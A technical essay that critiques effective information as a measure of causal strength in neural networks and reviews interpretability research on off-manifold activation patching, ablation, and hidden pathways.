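Uniform noise can differ from the data in three ways. A unit may use only part of its range, it may use some values more often than others, and its value may depend on the values of other units. Entropy can separate these effects. Suppose that each of $n$ units has $B$ bins and that unit $i$ uses $b_i$ of them on the data. The noise has an entropy of $n\log_2 B$ and the recorded patterns have an entropy of $H(X)$. The gap between the two is

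$$n\log_2 B - H(X) = \sum_i \log_2\frac{B}{b_i} + \sum_i\big[\log_2 b_i - H(X_i)\big] + \Big[\sum_i H(X_i) - H(X)\Big]$$

The sums on the right measure the mismatch in range, frequencies and correlations, and none can be negative. Here is an example with two units and 8 bins.

| Mismatch | On the data | Under uniform noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Each unit uses only its lowest 4 bins | Each unit uses all 8 | 2 bits |
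| Frequencies | Each unit uses those bins ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ of the time | Each unit uses all bins equally often | 0.5 bits |
| Correlations | Both units are always in the same bin | The units are independent | 1.75 bits |

The total gap is 4.25 bits. The noise visits 64 cells and the data only 4.

A small error in each unit's range has a large effect in a wide layer. If the data cover 90% of every unit's range, all units fall inside the covered part in 53% of noise patterns for a layer of six units and 0.003% for a layer of a hundred.

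Marrow and colleagues' MNIST network, which has 25 inputs followed by six sigmoid units, starts with a much larger error. They drew its initial weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{25}$ and $1/\sqrt{25}$, or ±0.2. A typical unit's positive weights sum to about 1.25 and its negative weights to about −1.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no image can push such a unit's activation much below 0.22 or above 0.78. Each unit can therefore reach about 55% of the interval the noise covers, and the six units together can reach at most about 3% of the box. Training changes the weights and therefore this share, but the noise stays the same.

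An experimenter could correct the range and frequency of each unit's values by recording how often the unit takes each value and drawing the noise from those records. But drawing each unit's value independently would still break the correlations between units.

### Why independent noise fills a box

Noise drawn independently for each unit can produce any combination of the values that the units take individually. It therefore covers the same region as the network's own activations only if the network can also produce every such combination.

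Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a related operation, in which an experimenter copies some of the units' values from one natural pattern into another. They consider a region that such copies never leave. An experimenter can build any combination of values that the units take separately by copying in one unit's value at a time, each from a natural pattern that contains it, so the region must contain every such combination. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then it must be a box with sides parallel to the units' axes.

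Combining unit values from different natural activation patterns can produce a pattern that never occurs. Suppose the natural patterns of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

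With two units, this is a modest problem, because a disc covers 79% of the square around it. But a six-dimensional ball covers only 8% of its box, and a ten-dimensional ball 0.25%. The units in these regions are uncorrelated, since a high value in one doesn't make another more likely to be high than low. It only narrows the range left for the others, which is enough to leave most of the box empty in higher dimensions. If two units always have the same value, their activations lie on a diagonal line, which covers none of the square's area.

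### Counting cells in two small networks

With 8 bins per unit, a six-unit layer of the MNIST network has 262,144 cells. The training set has roughly 30,600 images of the digits 0 to 4. Even if every image fell in a different cell, the images would occupy only 12% of the cells. Since uniform noise samples all cells equally often, at least 88% of the interventions land in cells that contain no training image.

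The Iris network does worse because its dataset contains only 150 flowers, which fill at most 0.5% of the cells in a five-unit layer. Of the ten million noise samples that Marrow and colleagues used, at most about 46,000 fall in a cell that also contains a flower.

The true shares are probably well below these limits, because two images of the same digit often produce similar patterns, and training a network to sort digits favors making those patterns more similar. But the limits also depend on the number of bins per unit. With 2 bins per unit, the six-unit layer has only 64 cells, and the images could fill every one.

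This count also calls for caution because it partly reflects the size of the data set, and more images might fill more cells. For the first hidden layer of the Iris network, the linear equation limits the share of filled cells to 49%, however many flowers are measured. No such equation constrains the first hidden layer of the MNIST network, which has more inputs than units. To tell whether its empty cells would stay empty, one would need to know how the patterns spread out as data accumulate.

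### How few patterns networks use

Theorists have studied a simplified version of this question in ReLU networks by recording only whether each unit is on or off. A network with $N$ units has $2^N$ conceivable on/off patterns.

Suppose a single layer has two inputs. Each unit switches between on and off at a line in the input plane, and $m$ lines in general position divide the plane into $1 + m + m(m-1)/2$ regions, each with a different on/off pattern. Six units can therefore produce 22 of their 64 patterns, and 32 units can produce 529 of about 4.3 billion. In deeper layers the lines bend, and with carefully chosen weights the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

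Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that this growth doesn't normally happen. For networks with random weights and $d$ inputs, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!}$$

where $T$ is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and on how the biases vary. Depth doesn't appear in the formula.

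They then tried to increase the number of regions by training networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise arbitrary labels for random points in the plane, a task that many regions should help with. The theory predicts about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions before training. Training increased the number only by a small factor, leaving it far below the $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, conceivable on/off patterns. The regions cover the input plane and not just the training points, so this result concerns reachable patterns.

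This result is weaker evidence about networks with many inputs. Once there are as many inputs as units, the bound becomes $2^N$ and rules nothing out. For networks trained on MNIST images, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and in two-dimensional slices through image space. They again found numbers close to the prediction, with little change during training.

In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) used the shortage of patterns to simplify networks that model chemical processes. They removed units that were almost always off across the inputs of interest and merged units that switched on and off nearly together. On a problem that combined three such networks, this cut computing time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. Uniform noise would turn on the units that are almost always off and make units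 that normally switch together switch at different times.

For language models, most of the evidence comes from estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the activation patterns vary. A common estimator compares each pattern's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. If the patterns are locally spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the longer distance to the shorter is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty.

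The estimates are low. In six small, older models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok found intrinsic dimensions of 1% to 3% of the number available. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports values orders of magnitude below the available dimensions, which exceeded 3,500 in every model. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) also found that activations stayed close to low-dimensional surfaces in 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimated dimension typically rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards.

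These estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) initially found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions. When they matched the samples, with 25 different words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate. The estimates also depended on how many neighbours the estimator used.

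In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that the true dimension of activations cannot increase from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, yet published estimates regularly rise in the early layers. They also show that common estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high. In their view, the estimates instead reflect how evenly the activations' variance is spread over different directions. Strictly speaking, the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero, since a finite set of token sequences can produce only finitely many points.

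A rough estimate of the dimension is enough here. Suppose that a language model's activations filled a flat 30-dimensional slice through a stream of 4,096 numbers, with each number divided into 8 bins. The edges of the bins would cut the slice into at most about $10^{101}$ pieces, by the higher-dimensional version of the rule for how many pieces lines can cut a plane into. The box has about $10^{3699}$ cells. If the slice had 300 dimensions instead, the limit would rise to about $10^{722}$, still a tiny fraction of the cells in the box. A curved region could pass through more cells than a flat one, but it would have to be extremely convoluted to fill a noticeable share of them.

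In wide layers nearly all the interventions are off-manifold, and in the small networks most of them fall in cells without data. Whether this makes EI too high or too low depends on how the next layer responds to these patterns.

### Circuits with opposite errors

An XOR gate is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose that in normal use its inputs always agree and are both on half the time. The output is then always off and carries 0 bits. Under uniform noise, the inputs disagree in half the trials, so the output is on half the time and EI is 1 bit.

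An AND gate is on only if all its inputs are on. Take ten units that always agree and are on half the time, and connect them to an AND gate. In use the output simply follows the units, so it carries 1 bit. Uniform noise turns on all ten at once in only one trial in 1,024, which gives

$$EI = \tfrac{1}{1024}\log_2 1024 + \tfrac{1023}{1024}\log_2\tfrac{1024}{1023} = 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

A ten-input gate that copies the first unit and ignores the other nine provides a useful comparison.

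| Circuit | Patterns under noise | Patterns in use | EI | Information in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two agreeing units | 4 | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| AND of ten agreeing units | 1,024 | 2 | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
| Copy of one among ten agreeing units | 1,024 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In all three circuits, each unit is on half the time both in use and under noise. The noise therefore preserves each unit's range and frequency but breaks the correlations between units, which causes both errors. The error depends on whether the gate responds differently to the unused patterns, not on their share. The copying gate has as many unused patterns as the AND gate, yet its score is exactly right.

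The errors can also cancel. The XOR gate and the AND gate, placed side by side, form one layer with twelve inputs and two outputs. The layer's EI is 1.011 bits, and in use it carries 1 bit. But almost all of the EI comes from the XOR gate, which never switches on in use, while the AND gate carries the whole bit. An experimenter who compared only the totals would conclude that the unused patterns made no difference.

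An XOR gate whose inputs always match is an extreme case. If the inputs differ 1% of the time in use, the output carries 0.08 bits, and if they differ 10% of the time, it carries 0.47 bits. It carries the full 1 bit only if they differ half the time, as they do under noise.

A ReLU network can build this XOR gate from two units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose outputs are added in the next layer. If the inputs always agree, both units stay off and the gate cannot be detected from the network's behaviour. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) that observational data cannot show how a mechanism responds to combinations of inputs that never occur.

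Training doesn't reliably remove connections of this kind. In plain gradient descent, which Marrow and colleagues used, each change to a weight is proportional to the activation that passes through it. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. But when an experimenter randomises the input layer, that pixel varies as much as any other, and its effects through these untrained weights count towards the score.

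## What interventions on larger models show about off-manifold activations

Researchers have computed effective information (EI) mainly on tiny networks, so no one has directly measured how off-manifold patterns affect EI in a large network. The closest evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do, often by overwriting some activations and observing the output.

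The standard technique is activation patching, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates with landmarks. An experimenter runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activations of one component. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the same component with the stored values. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably carries information about the location. EI also overwrites activations, but it redraws every unit in a layer at random, whereas patching changes part of a pattern that came from a real prompt.

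### How far interventions move activations

The earlier disc example showed that even a patch built entirely from natural values can leave the natural region. Grant and colleagues tested whether common interventions on language models do this in practice.

| Method | What it does to an activation pattern |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between the average patterns of two conditions |
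| Sparse autoencoder | Replaces the pattern with a reconstruction from a small number of learned features |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Finds directions that seem to carry a chosen variable and swaps the values along them between two runs |

They applied the first two methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, and took the third from an earlier DAS experiment. They compared the altered patterns with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to match another. They then subtracted the distance between two sets of natural patterns so that ordinary variation wouldn't count.

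All three methods moved the patterns away from the natural distribution. The sparse autoencoder result is the most striking, because a reconstruction is supposed to copy the original pattern. But Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these methods are invalid. Whether the distance matters depends on what the rest of the network does with the altered pattern.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

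Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test. One kind lies in directions that don't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two units, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Another kind occurs when later layers depend only on the sign of a value. Suppose that a large value in one unit naturally always occurs with a large value in another. A patch that paired a large value with a small one would create an unnatural pattern, but the output would stay the same if the signs did.

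A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural patterns but affects behaviour under the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, that feed three ReLU units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

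The network adds the three outputs and assigns the pattern to class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural patterns. The experimenter subtracts the average class-B pattern from the average class-A pattern, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each class-B pattern.

| Pattern | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
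| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision to class A. The first does so entirely through $u_3$, which no natural pattern activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the first patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

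As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched pattern to the nearest mixture of natural class-A patterns. For the first patch this is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a total of zero, so the decision is lost. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from a hidden pathway. But the check can't tell the two patches apart in this example. The second patched pattern has the same nearest mixture, so its success disappears too, although it relied on $u_1$, a unit that class A normally uses.

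They also worry about dormant behaviour, in which an intervention looks safe in one context but changes the output in another. They extend the same circuit with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The first patched pattern switches to class C once the context value exceeds 0.75, while a natural pattern switches only above 1.25. A test that kept the context value below 0.75 would not reveal the difference.

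Makelov and colleagues had described a related trap in 2023. Suppose that a direction $v_1$ distinguishes two prompts but later layers ignore it, while a direction $v_2$ could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. An experimenter who patches along their combination, $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}v_1 + \frac{\Delta}{2}v_2$$

to the activations, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the prompts along $v_1$. The first term has no effect. The second pushes the dormant direction by $\Delta/2$ and changes the output, so the patched direction seems to carry a variable that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

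### Planting hidden pathways in language models

These examples show that interventions can mislead, but not how often they do. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to about seven billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest level reached on any test prompt, so it stayed off in normal use. After an intervention, they could switch the pathway off and check whether the decision flipped.

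They used two tasks, choosing a verb to agree with a singular or plural noun and choosing between "he" and "she". Across about 1.4 million interventions, they tested whether distance from natural patterns could identify the successes that relied on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random success of this kind above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

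On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural pattern scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural patterns than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

This is a problem for software that screens patches by distance. The *reward-lens* (2026) library, for example, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the data vary along it. The library flags any activation with a distance above 2 and classifies it as pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect it could have had. A patch that genuinely succeeds also has a large effect, so this rule can't separate the two. The threshold also looks too low. The average squared distance of natural patterns equals the number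 of dimensions, so a typical natural pattern with 4,096 dimensions has a distance of about 64, unless the software rescales the distance. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the same distance measure scored from 0.28 to 0.82.

Their own test instead restricts each unit in the later layers to the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision's margin disappears. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, scoring between 0.82 and 1.00. It worked much worse when they spread a pathway over 128 existing units and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural, with scores between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also moved the later activations towards nearby natural patterns did better in most cases, but still scored 0.48 for pronouns on one model.

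EI usually involves the kind of activations that are hard for this test. Uniform noise keeps each unit within a fixed range. Where that range matches the data, all the remaining error comes from how often values occur and how they combine across units, both of which are unnatural.

Liu and Chen also ran their test on the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later units outside their natural ranges. This is reassuring only about out-of-range units, because on models with planted pathways the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of the cases where each unit was in range and only the combination was unnatural.

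Liu and Chen found one exception in the unmodified models. When they ran DAS on Qwen2.5-7B but barred it from the most obvious directions, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range activity. They call these 49 successes "candidates" because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the model never uses the mechanism.

DAS is more likely than a random intervention to find hidden pathways, because it optimises for the desired output. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes went through planted pathways when those pathways drove units out of range. Uniform noise will also activate many hidden pathways, even without optimisation, because it gives every combination of activations equal weight.

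### Keeping interventions close to the data

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS chooses its directions. DAS normally chooses directions along which a swap produces the expected output. Their counterfactual latent loss adds a penalty on the distance between the swapped activation pattern and an expected one, counting only the directions that carry the variables. To get the expected pattern for each swap, they average natural patterns from cases where the variables have the values that the swap should produce.

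They tested the loss on a small network that sorts artificial activation patterns into ten classes. Training on it instead of on the output reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.043 to 0.024. Accuracy fell slightly, from 98.1% to 97.7%. The new directions also worked better on groups of classes that the training had left out. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in this distance. This is a correlation across different training methods, so it doesn't show that the distance caused the errors.

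Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss penalises harmless divergence as much as pernicious divergence. Liu and Chen tried a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied on planted out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped only when DAS had access to the directions the model uses. When they barred DAS from those directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

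Another approach is to choose parts of the activation space that an experimenter can recombine safely. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the space into subspaces that share as little information as possible. If two subspaces were completely independent, any value of one could occur with any value of the other, so swaps between them would keep activations natural. Independent noise would also keep them natural if applied to these subspaces instead of to single units.

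### What to put in place of a component

Unlike patching, which inserts information from another run, ablation removes information to see how much the network needs it. The experimenter still has to replace the component's output with some value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists the common choices: zero, the component's average over the data, its value on a randomly chosen input, its original value plus Gaussian noise, and, in counterfactual ablation, its value on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.

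Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's activation can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce a state that never arose in training.

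To limit spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each constant, and the best constant does no more damage than that average. Any extra damage from another such method must therefore come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on components of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names.

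| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average value | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a practical consequence, a reduced model has to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

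More surprisingly, replacing a component's activation with its value on a random input did more damage than replacing it with the average, even though only the random-input values were certain to be ones the component produces. A real value from the wrong input can conflict with the network's other activations, while an average tends to be less specific to any one input.

Li and Janson select the best constant for doing little damage, without requiring it to be natural, so it could lie off-manifold in a place where the network happens to still perform well. Low damage is therefore not evidence that an intervention stayed on the manifold.

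Gaussian noise is the closest of these methods to EI's procedure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with replacing a word by a similar one. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input). After corrupting the prompt either way, they restored selected components to see which ones recovered the correct answer.

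In a test of factual knowledge on GPT-2 XL, the most important layers appeared two to five times more important with noise than with word replacement. Changing the corruption method could therefore change an experimenter's conclusion about where the model stores facts.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in the name-completion task. Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between words, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58. Word replacement swapped the roles of the two names but kept this pattern, while noise split the weight between them, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the components that normally guide these heads recovered the answer fully after word replacement, but only about half as well after noise.

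So the noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that earlier results with noise are wrong, but they recommend word replacement wherever possible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) likewise advises patching instead of ablation in most situations.

### True to the model or true to the data

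A similar disagreement arose earlier over Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output. Each step requires values for the features not yet added. The interventional version draws these from the data without regard to the features already added, while the conditional version draws only values that occur together with the values of those features.

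The two versions agree when the features are independent. Suppose instead that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The table shows how each version explains the output when both are 1.

| Model | Interventional values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Conditional values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | ½ and −½ | 0 and 0 |

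In 2020 Hugh Chen and colleagues described the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". The first row is a case for being true to the model, because the conditional version gives $x_2$ half the credit for predicting $x_1$, even though $x_2$ isn't in the formula. The same year, Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum defended the interventional version on causal grounds. A model's inputs are causes of its output, and someone running the model can set one input without changing the others.

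The second row supports being true to the data. The output is always zero in use, but the interventional version assigns the features large, opposite contributions based entirely on inputs that never occur. Christopher Frye and colleagues objected that explanations based on such inputs can be wrong, and can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute when other features carry the same information.

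Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know which change would reverse a decision needs an explanation of the model. A biologist who uses a model to find genes related to a disease cares more about the relationships in the data.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a further argument against relying on data alone for activations inside a network. Suppose the recorded patterns never vary in some direction. One could add to the network's response a term that depends only on movement in that direction. The term would be zero on every recorded pattern, so no statistic of the recorded data could reveal it, but it could change the effect of an intervention in that direction by any amount. The data therefore don't even determine whether that effect is positive or negative.

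Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models by removing single features and trying to predict whether the output would rise or fall. Predictions from gradients, which describe how the network responds to small changes, had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from correlations in the recorded activations. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the recorded activations could vary in at most ten directions. More prompts would have covered more directions, but the principle would still apply to any directions left uncovered.

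EI is on the "true to the model" side, but it goes further than interventional Shapley values. The Shapley calculation breaks the link between features but still draws their values from the data. EI also discards how often each value occurs in the data and which part of the range the data's values fall in. The causal argument for setting inputs independently therefore supports only part of what EI does.

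### From single claims to an average over all patterns

These patching and ablation studies test whether a particular intervention supports a particular claim about behaviour. EI involves no expected answer, and it counts any difference in the next layer that shows up in the experimenter's bins. A divergence that leaves the network's decision unchanged may therefore not be harmless for EI, because it can still move the next layer's units into different bins. Divergence in directions that don't affect the next layer is still harmless.

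Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows how much an unused pathway can contribute. A unit computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and the network's decision depends on the sign of $y$. On natural patterns $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and the other two determine the result. Take a target pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), for which $y$ is 1, and a source pattern (3, 3, −1, −1), for which it is −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and a $y$ of −1. The patch produces the source's decision, although $h_2$ has no net effect on any natural pattern.

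In a patching study, this is one misleading result that a second experiment could expose. Under independent noise with the same range for all four activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$ almost never cancel. Together they account for 80% of the variance of $y$, compared with none when the network runs normally.

The same difference in scale applies to hidden pathways in general. Suppose interventions that trigger a hidden pathway have ten times the effect of those that don't. If 0.8% of interventions trigger one, the average effect is about 7% too high. If 88% do, the average is nearly nine times what it should be. In a six-unit layer of the MNIST network, at least 88% of uniform interventions land in cells without training images. Many of those patterns may be harmless, so the real error would probably be smaller, but a low failure rate in patching studies is no reason to expect a small error in EI.

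*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how changing the intervention distribution affects an average of this kind. It compared a network trained on MNIST with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of the kept units' activations with their values on another image, making the corresponding change in both networks, and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer.

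When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced (about 26 units per test), the networks agreed 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance (about 128 units), they agreed 68.9% of the time. Both tests used the same networks and took every replacement value from a real image. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution used. EI uses a single distribution, which is more disruptive than either of these because it redraws every unit independently and takes no values from data.

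EI may still be right to count hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues say in their conference slides that the harm from an off-manifold intervention depends on whether the experimenter claims to have found "a" pathway that does something or "the" pathway that does it. An off-manifold intervention can establish the first claim, because the pathway exists in the weights. If EI measures mechanism, meaning what a layer would do from any state, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ belong in the score even though they always cancel in use. Whether they also belong in a measure of how strongly one layer drives the next depends on what causal strength means.

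## Whether causal strength should depend on which states occur

The case for setting every state equally often rests on four claims: causal strength belongs to a mechanism and not to its users; randomising a cause removes the influence of common causes on it; causal claims concern what did not happen as well as what did; and a network's ability to generalise concerns unseen data. All four are largely right, but each supports a weaker conclusion than equal weight for every activation pattern in the box.

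### A switch does not grow stronger with use

The household lamp example showed the problem with weighting states by how often they occur, since the score changed with people's habits while the wiring stayed the same. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, add the case of systems that settle into fixed states. For example, if a marble rests in the left of two dips in a tray and an observer only ever sees it there, the mutual information between its position now and its position a moment later is zero. But the marble would also stay in the right dip if someone moved it there, so placing it in each dip equally often gives 1 bit.

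Janzing and colleagues nevertheless hold that causal strength should depend on how often states occur. One of their postulates is that if $X$ causes $Y$ and nothing else connects them, the strength of the connection equals their observed mutual information. They considered channel capacity as an alternative, which measures "potential" influence, while mutual information measures "factual" influence. They prefer mutual information because it reflects how much the frequent changes in $X$ affect $Y$, and because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. The first reason also applies to neural networks, but the second doesn't, because an experimenter can run the weights on any pattern.

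Janzing and colleagues' locality postulate makes causal strength depend only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes take each combination of values. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes this as independence from how the cause depends on its own causes. For example, if two sets of early layers have different weights but produce the same patterns equally often, the next layer must get the same score with either set.

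Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to settle the remaining disagreement, which is about frequencies. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) show that causal specificity, or how finely a cause controls its effect, is not well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) therefore does not fix these probabilities, and generalises an earlier measure that made them uniform.

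Effective information (EI) and channel capacity both assign probabilities to input states without regard to how often those states occur in use, and their values can differ greatly. The capacity of a deterministic layer is $\log_2$ of the number of distinct outputs it can produce. For the AND gate with ten inputs, capacity is 1 bit, while EI is 0.011 bits.

A redundant state can also affect EI and capacity differently. If an ordinary light switch is given a third position that, like "down", turns the light off, the light is on in only a third of the trials, and EI falls from 1 bit to 0.92. Hoel would count the loss as degeneracy, which is a fair description of the new switch. But its user can control the light as well as before, and the capacity is still 1 bit.

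One defense of the uniform distribution is that it is neutral. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) calls a maximum-entropy intervention a "maximally unbiased probe" because it adds no arbitrary correlations beyond what the experimenter means to set. But the maximum-entropy distribution depends on the constraints, and *A Law of Emergence* itself imposes one. An experimenter who knows nothing about which states occur has reason to try them all equally often. With a trained network, however, the experimenter also has the earlier layers and usually some of the data, and needs a separate reason to ignore them.

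### Randomising removes common causes

Comolatti and Hoel favour the maximum-entropy distribution partly because it severs common causes, and Marrow and colleagues call randomisation "the gold standard for causation in the sciences". These are good reasons to randomise, but not to randomise uniformly, as the lopsided A/B test showed.

For a whole layer, there is usually no common cause to remove. In a plain feedforward network, the earlier layers can affect the next layer's pattern $Y$ only through the current layer's pattern $X$. Once $X$ is fixed, $Y$ is fixed as well, whether an experimenter or an image produced $X$:

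$$P(Y|do(X=x)) = P(Y|X=x)$$

for every pattern $x$ that occurs. The mutual information between the two layers in ordinary use is therefore already causal. An experimenter who drew whole patterns at random from the recordings and inserted them would get the same number.

This holds only if every path from the earlier layers to $Y$ passes through $X$. The output of a single transformer block doesn't meet this condition, because the residual stream also carries information around the block. Earlier activations then influence both the block's output and later activations, which makes them a common cause of both. The condition is met if $X$ is the entire residual stream at every position in the text.

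Single units are different because units in the same layer share their inputs. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe a coin toss that sets two units, $X$ and $Y$, to the same value. The mutual information between the units is 1 bit, although neither affects the other. Their measure, information flow, correctly gives zero. It uses the effects of interventions but weights them by the system's own probabilities, so a measure can exclude correlation due to common causes without using uniform weights.

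Even so, varying one unit while holding the other fixed produces combinations that never occur in normal use. Ay and Polani show how much the measured information flow can depend on these combinations. In one version of their system, a third unit $Z$ always copies $X$. In another, $Z$ copies $X$ when $X$ and $Y$ agree and is random when they differ. Because $X$ and $Y$ always agree in normal use, the two versions behave identically. But when an experimenter sets $Y$ independently, the flow from $X$ to $Z$ is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

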